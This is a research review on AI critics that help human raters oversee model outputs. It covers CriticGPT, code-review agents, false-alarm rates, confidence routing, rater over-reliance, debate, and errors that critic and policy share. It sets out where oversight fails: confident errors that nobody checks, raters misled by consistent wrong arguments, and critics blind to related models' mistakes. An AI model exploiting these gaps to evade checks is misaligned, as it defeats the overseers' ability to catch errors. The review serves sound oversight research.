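Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model both to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. The model learned by imitating human examples, without a reward. In the main experiment, raters listed as many faults as they could find in summaries of passages of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens, with no time limit. In half of the conditions they also saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people who had planted a fault that was hard to spot.

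Raters found the planted fault 45% of the time with suggestions and 27% without. The people who had planted the faults decided whether a critique had identified them, so this result doesn't depend on the raters' opinions of their own critiques. The same people judged whether each of the other critiques was valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques that raters made with suggestions and 73% of those made without.

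Raters made more mistakes with help, even though the share of their critiques that were valid stayed about the same. They made an average of 0.96 valid critiques per summary with help and 0.62 without. Based on the shares of valid critiques, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. If the same happens with sound summaries, a developer who rejects a summary whenever a rater reports a fault will also reject more good summaries.

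Raters criticised 54% of the model's own summaries without help and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional criticism concerned minor faults, especially omissions, although raters also found more major ones. Some of the additional criticism was surely deserved, but we can't tell how much because these summaries had no planted faults to check it against.

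Summaries like these are not very hard to judge, since each took people at most about ten minutes. The critic had also learned from critiques written by the same group of raters, so it probably pointed out faults that a more patient member of the group would have found. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether critics make up for raters' limited attention, but not of whether they make up for missing knowledge.

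A critic can help only with faults it can put into words. To measure how much critiques leave out, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and chose the better one in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a fault. In the second, it wrote a critique of each, and a person judged which critique described the more serious fault. The first method picked better summaries, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. The model's estimates therefore used information missing from its critiques, but that information was not necessarily about faults. For example, the model may have recognised the writing style of people whose summaries tended to be worse.

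Among the artificial tasks, estimates did better than critiques on a logic puzzle but worse on addition and reading comprehension. McAleese and colleagues later compared critic models for code with a detector trained to recognise altered programs. In the 10% of cases where the detector was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

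CriticGPT is a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to write critiques instead of answers. First, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the inserted bugs became noticeably subtler.

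The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. Contractors rated on seven-point scales whether each critique named the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained false alarms or nitpicks. They also ranked the critiques by overall quality. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the critic to raise the predicted score.

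The inserted bugs gave raters something definite to look for. On unaltered programs, two raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on such programs did much worse. But contractors don't make the same mistakes as a language model. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to omit many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

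After training, CriticGPT uses a search to decide how many faults to report. The search makes the critic quote a passage of the answer and draws four versions of the critique from there. It keeps the two with the highest reward scores, makes the critic quote another passage in each, and again draws four versions of both. Three such rounds bring the total to 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques. The search returns the one with the highest value of

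reward score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A larger λ produces longer critiques, which are more likely both to mention any given bug and to contain false alarms. OpenAI's standard setting produced four comments on average. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for raters, because finding out would require a separate round of RLHF for each setting.

### CriticGPT, human reviewers and teams

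The first test used bugs that contractors had inserted. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and both CriticGPT and an untrained critic (ChatGPT with instructions to criticise) caught many more of the bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on a typical program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and then because the libraries were unfamiliar and the bugs were difficult.

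The second test used errors that ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier rater had caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons. This smaller margin probably gives a better idea of ordinary rating work, since the errors are natural. But because a rater had already caught each one, the test leaves out the convincing errors that every rater missed, which matter most here.

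McAleese and colleagues also gave human reviewers CriticGPT's comments as a first draft to edit. These teams wrote much more complete critiques than people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The teams' critiques had fewer false alarms and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people without help. This is because the reviewers mainly filtered the critic's work, deleting comments often and adding them less often. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones in 60.4% of comparisons and CriticGPT's in 62.8%, a difference too small to show which was better.

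The people who judged the critiques came from the same pool as the reviewers who had missed the bugs. This matters little for judging whether a critique named a known bug, because they had the bug's description in front of them, and they agreed with one another most on this question. It matters more for false alarms, because a contractor who doesn't know a library well enough to find a bug in it may also fail to see that a confident comment about it is wrong. The true rate of false alarms may therefore have been higher than the measured rate, and raters may have preferred the critic partly because its comments sounded expert.

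OpenAI also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had rated flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique described a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

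The 24% is a share of the answers CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% is a share of answers that no critic had selected, so the difference does not mean that the critic found four times as many bad answers. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all answers, contractors would mark down 0.25 × 24%, or 6%, of the whole set, the same share as second raters without a critic. They would need only a quarter of the reviews, which makes a critic useful for choosing which answers to check again. But there were no gold labels, so contractors may have lowered some ratings because they accepted false alarms.

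One experiment did compare raters' verdicts with actual correctness, and it found that critiques gave no significant help. Contractors saw pairs of programs for hard competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct program without running any code. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve such problems, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that a single critique could not match that effort. The critic was also an early version without the search. Even so, the experiment raises the possibility that critics help least with the errors that raters find most convincing.

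### Code reviewers in daily use

The best-documented critics of 2025 and 2026 are code reviewers, whose comments go to software developers instead of paid raters. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe one that OpenAI trained as part of its programming model GPT-5-Codex. It reviews every pull request (a proposed change to a shared program) at OpenAI, and in October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. They considered CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use because its design suited simpler tasks. The new reviewer can read the whole project and run code. When they gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

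OpenAI deliberately lets this reviewer miss some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Let p be the probability that a comment is right, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it, and F the further damage from a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise

pS − V − (1 − p)F.

This is positive when p is greater than (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment on a bug that would take up an hour later is worth making if p is at least about 21%. If the bug would take up only 6 minutes, the reviewer should be about 94% sure. Paid raters can't switch the critic off, and a missed error may affect training, so a critic for raters should probably report more of its doubtful findings.

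Developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for human-written ones. A change suggests that the developer found the comment useful, but it doesn't prove that the comment was right, and a developer may ignore a correct comment about something trivial. In a test on known problems in OpenAI's own code, the reviewer also found fewer problems in code written by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues consider it similarly effective on both kinds of code so far. Both results were lower for Codex's code, though, which is worrying because a critic for raters will mostly read the work of models, often ones closely related to itself.

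### Bugs that current reviewers miss

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how many known bugs current reviewers find. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, includes 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with one bug that people later confirmed. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half someone found it afterwards. The reviewing agent doesn't know there is a bug. It can explore the project and run code, and it ranks its comments by severity. Three judge models then decide whether a comment describes the known bug.

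In its first five comments, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. The best result in February 2026 was 47.7%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Found in first comment | In first three | In first five | Comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.2% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.6% | 53.8% | 57.3% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3% | 63.3% | 71.9% | 6.3 |

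A developer who read only one comment would have seen an improvement of 6 points instead of 24. Much of the progress came from longer lists of comments, which CRBugBench does not penalise because it counts only the known bug and ignores false alarms. *CR-Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark, sorts every comment into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise to expose reviewers that find many bugs by commenting a lot.

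Yang, He and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They count human reviewers as having caught all of the bugs in the first half and none in the second, so the human rate is 50% by construction. The agent found 64.2% of the bugs in the second half, so the combined rate is the average of 100% and 64.2%. This assumes that people would accept every correct comment and would still find as many bugs themselves while reading the agent's list. They cite a controlled study that gives reason to doubt this. Expert developers who received a model's reviews found more minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and they did not save time.

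Agents did worse where the assumption that checking is easy is weakest. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of other files or a test run. Larger changes were also harder. On 800 pull requests from two large private projects, detection was up to 25.5 points lower than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private projects were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source ones, but this difference accounts for only a fifth of the drop. Some agents were also misled by descriptions of the change or comments in the code, as a hurried human reader might be.

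### False alarms

A critic can catch every error by flagging everything, so its detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Dong (2026) reports both in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept only those that passed the tests included with the problem. Hidden tests then showed that some were still wrong. Like the programs that fooled Wen and colleagues' raters, these had passed simple tests despite being wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read 110 wrong and 150 correct programs eight times each, without seeing the hidden tests. Dong counted a program as flagged if the model reported a fault serious enough to block it in at least one of the eight readings.

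The table gives Dong's rates and then illustrates what they could mean for raters. The illustration uses the formulas for f′ and n′ with f = 0.65 and n = 0.2, and assumes that half of the programs are correct. "Careful" raters accept 90% of flags on wrong programs and 20% of flags on correct ones.

| Critic | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Error rate, raters who believe every flag | Error rate, careful raters |
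|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| One model, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 39% | 35% |
| Three kinds of model, twenty readings | 48.2% | 36.0% | 41% | 31% |

Adding more critics helps raters who can check the critics' reports but makes credulous raters slightly worse. The illustration is probably too favourable, because Dong counts any flag on a wrong program as a success, even if the critic objected to something harmless. The illustration also assumes that critics and raters miss errors independently.

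The first three kinds of model never flagged 57 of the 110 wrong programs. Two model raters judged that in 44 of these, the problem description did not determine what the hidden tests required. If they are right, careful reading could not have revealed those errors, just as no one could have guessed the function name in the SWE-bench Verified example. But one of the two raters was the agent that had run the experiments, and they classified the programs after the results were available.

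A critic's results depend heavily on its threshold for flagging faults. A stronger model from the same company as the program's author blocked only 3.6% of wrong programs and 3.3% of correct ones. When Dong counted every fault it mentioned, however minor, the figures rose to 59.1% and 34.0%. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) reports similar differences among models that checked automatically generated programming tasks. GPT-5 missed 63% of the problematic tasks and raised false alarms on 15.4% of the sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 missed 7.9% and raised false alarms on 61.5%. A senior human annotator missed 0.9% and raised false alarms on 30.8%.

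The wording of the instructions also affects how many steps a critic flags. In another of Dong's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra checked single steps of scientific programs. When the instructions opened with the whole research problem, it flagged 87.7% of wrong steps and 68.7% of correct ones, sometimes because a step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step as the thing to check, it flagged 72.8% of wrong steps and 36.0% of correct ones. Some of the remaining flags on correct steps may be justified, because Dong found tests that were too weak and contradictions in the benchmark's instructions.

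Ordinary software can find some errors without a critic model. Dong had a program check whether every number in a report matched its source, and it caught all 49 inconsistent reports. It caught none of the 25 reports in which the same false result appeared in the report, the results file and the log, whereas the model flagged 23 of them. Developers who let software check what it can leave fewer claims for raters to verify.

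A second model can also filter the critic's comments before a rater sees them. *CIVER* (2026) tests each comment by changing the program. A comment that describes a real fault should stop applying after a targeted repair, but should still apply after an unrelated edit. The resulting scores distinguished defective code from its repaired version with 77% accuracy, which is well above chance if the two are equally common but would still leave raters with many comments to check.

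### Marking the decisive error in an agent's record

Critics are especially attractive for judging AI agents, whose records are too long for most people to read closely. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed attempts by search agents averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, 13 times the length of the QuALITY passages. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a few places where the agent might have gone wrong. Human annotators then checked each proposal against the record and could move, relabel or discard it. The model had seen the correct answer, which makes errors much easier to find but would not be available to a critic for ordinary ratings.

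Only one person labelled each record, so the study can't show how strongly the proposals influenced the labels. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) addresses this by having three people label each record and comparing their majority choice with the steps models had proposed. No single model consistently determined the majority choice. The comparison is reassuring but indirect, since it includes no group that labelled records without proposals.

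Finding the step that caused an agent to fail is difficult even with help. For each of 110 records of programming agents, three annotators chose this step, ignoring mistakes that the agent later corrected. In 24 cases, no two annotators chose the same step. The researchers excluded these cases, so the agreement they report for the remaining 86 makes the task look easier than it is. A mistake that leads to failure only through later steps is hard to confirm from one quoted passage, as is a bug spread over many lines.

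*Counsel* (2026) has people judge the critics' reports directly, on whether the critic marked the right place and whether its explanation was sound. To save effort, annotators read only records in which a critic had flagged something. This can show how often reports are wrong, but not how many faults the critics missed. A developer who reviews only flagged outputs would have the same problem.

### Errors marked in advance in translations

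Machine translation offers some of the best measurements of how critics affect people's work. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 mark likely errors in translations from English into German. Professional translators corrected the marks and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. The marking system tends to mark too much rather than too little, which Zouhar and colleagues consider an advantage because deleting a wrong mark takes less time than searching for a missing one.

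With this help, translators marked an average of 1.63 errors per passage, compared with 0.45 without it. Their time per passage fell only slightly, from 58 to 52 seconds. Zouhar and colleagues emphasise the fall in time per marked error, from 71 to 31 seconds. But GPT-4 alone had marked 1.51 errors per passage, so much of this fall comes from marks that translators only had to leave in place.

When GPT-4 had marked one error in a passage, the translators removed the mark 28% of the time. To test whether they had stopped looking for errors themselves, Zouhar and colleagues inserted obvious nonsense that GPT-4's marks did not cover. In one example, a sentence about postponing a meeting mentions squirrels. Translators who saw GPT-4's marks caught the nonsense in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for those who did not. However, those who saw the marks were less likely to score the damaged translation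 below the original (76% of cases, compared with 86%). Neither group did well, given how obvious the nonsense was. A fluent mistranslation that GPT-4 had missed would be a harder test of over-reliance, in which raters follow an assistant's errors.

Translators with help also agreed more about the scores, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.38 without help. Better judgment may explain part of this, but they all started from the same marks, so they would have agreed more even if the marks were wrong. A GPT-4 translation system came first both in GPT-4's marks and in the scores of the translators who worked from them, which is one sign of shared error. Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method favours systems built on the same model as the critic. Using a critic from a different model family would reduce this problem, but not errors the families share.

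*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports a clearer gain with the detailed error marking that Freitag and colleagues used. Raters who started from errors marked by strong language models produced better ratings than raters who started from scratch, with no additional human work.

Such help may not replace better raters. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), annotators recruited to stricter standards marked 3.34 errors per passage, while ordinary annotators using nearly the same method marked 0.65. The stricter group also took 2.46 minutes per passage, compared with 34 seconds for the ordinary annotators. A more thorough method raised the count to 4.66. The passages differ from those of Zouhar and colleagues, so the counts are not directly comparable, and some of the extra marks may be nitpicks. Still, selecting more qualified annotators and giving them more time increased the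 number of marked errors about fivefold without a critic, a larger change than GPT-4's marks produced.

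## How AI assistance can mislead the rater

A critic's comments can be wrong, as when CriticGPT invents bugs, so a rater has to decide which ones to believe. She may accept wrong comments and judge worse than she would have alone (over-reliance), or ignore comments that were right (under-reliance). A developer can warn raters to be sceptical, but raters who cannot tell good advice from bad will then ignore more of both.

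A rater and an assistant together can therefore do worse than the assistant alone. Suppose the assistant is right about a share a of the items. The rater gives the right verdict on a share r of those items, and on a share w of the items the assistant gets wrong. Their joint accuracy is

ar + (1 − a)w,

whereas accepting every one of the assistant's verdicts gives an accuracy of a. The rater improves on the assistant only if (1 − a)w, the errors she corrects, exceeds a(1 − r), the right verdicts she spoils. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, a rater who overturns 5% of its right verdicts has to correct more than 45% of its wrong ones. If it is right 97% of the time, the same rater makes the result worse even if she corrects every error.

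### When a team does worse than its better member

This happens in many kinds of task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

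Teams of people and AI did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people (−0.54). Both outcomes occurred in one experiment, which used an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's predictions. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the predictions, which is less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting every prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

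In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern in experiments with generative AI. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that included the AI alone). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying data may be wrong. Both analyses compare the team with whichever member scored higher in the same experiment. In a small experiment, that member may have scored higher partly by luck, which makes the team look somewhat worse than it is.

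If a developer's raters are less accurate than the available AI, assistance will probably improve their ratings, but using the AI alone might improve them more. The raters are worth keeping if the developer can identify items on which they do better than the AI. In the newer analysis, teams also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although this result was exploratory.

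### Sending uncertain items to people

One way to divide the work is confidence-based routing, in which the developer accepts the AI's rating when its confidence is high and sends the remaining items to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate, and the gold label was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking.

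The AI rater was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict from the rest. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that gave this verdict, which can range from 0.5 to 1.

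The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters were 475 people from Prolific with no special skill in fact-checking. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

Jain and colleagues then sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these, the majority vote was 71.3% accurate and the AI only 60.5%. If q is the share of items that go to people, and h and m are the accuracies of people and the model on those items, routing raises overall accuracy by

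q(h − m) = (280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points,

from 87.7% to 89.3%. That amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it, which favours routing. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the choice of 0.62 is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Routing does not catch the AI's confident errors. The AI misjudged about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that went to people, so no person checked the other 125 or so. Even perfect raters would therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. In training, the policy could learn to repeat the false statements that the AI approved and no person checked.

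### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

People were more accurate than the AI on the 280 uncertain sentences, so raters who deferred to it there would become less accurate. Jain and colleagues tested whether its output could still help them. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two opposed arguments. Every display included a warning that the information could be misleading.

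The table gives the accuracy of individual raters. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 69.3% or 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed arguments | no significant change | no significant change | 64.9% |

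The accuracy of raters without help is 69.3% in the paper's chart but 67.3% in its statistical appendix. The breakdown by the AI's verdict is consistent with 67.3%, so evidence probably raised accuracy by 6 points rather than 4.

Evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but when it was wrong, raters did about 16 points worse than without help. Showing the AI's confidence did not prevent this. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Search results alone made no measurable difference, which suggests that the AI helped mainly by picking out the relevant quotations, but the difference between search results alone and search results with evidence was not statistically significant.

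In the condition with opposed arguments, raters saw one full output arguing for "accurate" and another arguing for "inaccurate". They had about twice as much to read as in any other condition, and may have ignored it. The model also had not been trained to argue for both sides.

The result for evidence is less certain than the table suggests. Showing evidence was the only one of nine forms of help that significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.023), but across nine independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value this low about 19% of the time. The raters who saw only evidence never saw the AI's wrong verdicts. The AI may have quoted sound evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case the quotations alone would not have misled them. The 64.0% therefore doesn't show that raters can resist misleading evidence, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

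Paying for accuracy did not stop raters from over-relying on the AI. In three further groups, raters who reached 80% accuracy earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. On the sentences the AI had misjudged, unaided raters offered this bonus did better than unaided raters without it (67.1% compared with 61.4%). But raters who were offered the bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than the unaided raters offered it, so lack of effort was probably not the main reason they followed wrong verdicts.

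### Practice and the 91.3% figure

Jain and colleagues report their highest accuracy, 91.3%, for routing combined with evidence, compared with 89.3% for routing with unaided raters. But the unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, while the ratings with evidence came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. Some raters in the later round may therefore have had practice, so the 2-point gain may reflect practice as well as the evidence.

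A still later round shows how much practice can help. Unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing with their majority votes reached 90.3%, halfway from 89.3% to 91.3%, even though each vote included fewer ratings than before. Routing with the votes of other raters in the same round, who saw evidence, reached 90.5%. The evidence made no significant difference to accuracy on the uncertain sentences.

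The full display, including confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). By this time unaided raters were well ahead of the AI's 60.5% on these sentences, so raters had more accuracy to lose by following it.

The comparison in the table better shows how evidence affects less practised raters, because all ten groups belonged to the same round. A gain of 6 points on 280 sentences amounts to about 0.9 points on the whole set, or 0.6 if the true gain was 4 points. A majority vote might increase the gain. So evidence probably accounts for some of the 2-point gain, but practice could account for half or more. Jain and colleagues mention practice as a possible reason for the high accuracy in that round.

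A developer cannot rely on a test of AI assistance that was run when the raters were new. To notice when the assistance stops helping, the developer would have to keep some raters working without it and periodically compare the two groups.

### Explanations and search results

An earlier experiment found the same danger in persuasive explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) received ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim and explained whether the claim was true, and it was right 78% of the time.

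Sixteen people worked in each of five conditions. The table groups everyone's results by whether ChatGPT's single explanation of the claim was right, including results from people who did not see that explanation.

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
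| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

Over all claims, people given explanations were 74% accurate and people given paragraphs were 73% accurate, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who saw only the claim. People given explanations would have been 78% accurate overall if they had accepted every explanation.

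Whether explanations or paragraphs help more depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the paragraphs, an explanation raises accuracy by 8 points when it is right and lowers it by 19 when it is wrong, so explanations are better only if the AI is right more than 19/27, or about 70%, of the time. On the low-confidence sentences of Jain and colleagues, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. If people reacted to it as they did to ChatGPT, they would be 66% accurate with explanations and 69% accurate with paragraphs. Routing therefore changes which kind of help is better, because it leaves people with the items on which the AI's conclusions are least reliable.

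People who correctly rejected an explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself (40.7% of such cases). For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave facts that confirmed it. A wrong explanation that is consistent doesn't give the reader this clue. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model argued more consistently for wrong answers after RLHF, so a critic trained on human approval might become harder to catch in the same way.

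Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on either kind of claim. But the study had only 16 people per condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People who saw both spent about as long on each claim as those who saw only the paragraphs, so they seem to have read the paragraphs.

More time for research does not reliably solve the problem either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers hard two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They were 74% accurate, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, and were 73% accurate. After their research, both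 groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues attribute such results partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Their freelancers knew GPT-4's answer before they looked for evidence, while the raters who benefited from evidence in the Google DeepMind experiment did not know the AI's verdict. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but together the results suggest that a developer should withhold the AI's verdict until raters have formed their own.

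Professional training may not protect against this. Rosbach and colleagues (2024), cited by Recchia and colleagues, observed confirmation bias when AI assisted in computational pathology, the computer analysis of tissue images. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined experiments, including some with doctors, and found that the type of participant made no significant difference to how human-AI teams performed.

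### Arguments for both sides

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The idea is that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, because an opponent can point out the flaws in a false answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions from QuALITY. The models could read the passage but the human judges could not. Each model wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds. Software marked the quotations that matched the passage exactly, and the judges were told to trust only those.

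Judges were 60% accurate when they saw only the question and the two possible answers, 78% with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% with a debate. People who read the whole passage without a time limit scored 89% on a larger set of these hard questions. When judges of debates chose wrongly, it was usually because the model on the correct side had argued weakly, often because it picked poor quotations.

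The debates also became more useful as the models became more persuasive. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues generated several arguments at a time and kept the one a judge would find most convincing. This lowered the judges' accuracy with a single adviser but raised it with two opponents. Training on human approval also selects for convincing arguments, so the result is a reason to prefer two opposed critics to one. The researchers did not test whether the result holds for human judges.

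Raters in ordinary work can usually see the answer and look up its sources, so a debate adds less. The judges in the QuALITY debates could see the passage only through the debaters' verified quotations, so they learned something new from each one. Jain and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, write that debate helps only when the debaters know something that the judge does not. The verified quotations also limited how far a model could mislead the judges. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a model could invent a story in which its answer was correct.

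Other attempts to show raters both sides have mostly reduced over-reliance without improving overall accuracy. In an experiment by Si and colleagues, showing raters arguments for both sides instead of a single explanation raised accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when it was right. Since the single explanations were right 78% of the time, the loss outweighs the gain.

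Recchia and colleagues had a more favourable result in a separate study of 192 people who questioned a GPT-3.5 model. The model's answer was right for three of the four questions each person received. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers were 73% accurate after the conversation, against 69% for those who did not. The difference was not significant in the planned test, and neither group was more accurate than the model. But in an exploratory analysis, those who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, with no sign that they did correspondingly worse on the others.

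Prior beliefs make debates harder to judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. An experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs beforehand and found that debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The researchers also report a benefit on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value of 1.0 means this result is not evidence of a benefit.

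A developer can also use debate to produce rewards without a human judge, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). That paper cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four oversight games. For a given gap in skill between overseer and model, debate succeeded most often, but success became rarer in all four games as the model grew stronger.

### Errors that critic and policy share

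Assistance works best when the assistant and the rater make different errors, as they largely did in the Google DeepMind experiment. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided raters misjudged 28.7% of the sentences the AI got right and 38.5% of those it got wrong. The correlation between the raters' errors and the AI's was only about 0.1, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 identical errors.

A critic also has to differ from the policy. If both models learned the same false claim in training, the critic will miss the error when the policy repeats it. Little is known about how often this happens. Jain and colleagues used a Gemini model to rate sentences written by Gemini, but the rater could search the web, which may have exposed some of the errors the models shared. The researchers did not compare it with a rater built on another company's model, so its error rate does not show whether using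 Gemini for both roles mattered.

A model can sometimes suggest how to find its own mistake. In the study of the freelancers, GPT-4 wrote the research lists for its own answers. When an answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one of the six or so points on the list would probably lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, though often fewer than half would. The lists still did not help the freelancers, perhaps because they could not tell which points mattered.

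The translation scores that favoured a GPT-4 system and OpenAI's reviews of Codex's code hint that critics share errors with related models. They don't show how often this happens, because the GPT-4 translations may have been the best and Codex's code may have contained fewer or subtler problems. To measure the rate, researchers would have to give the same wrong outputs to critics of similar ability, some related to the model that produced the outputs and some not, and count the errors that only the related critics missed.

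Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from a different family to check their AI agents' work and found high agreement, but they warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

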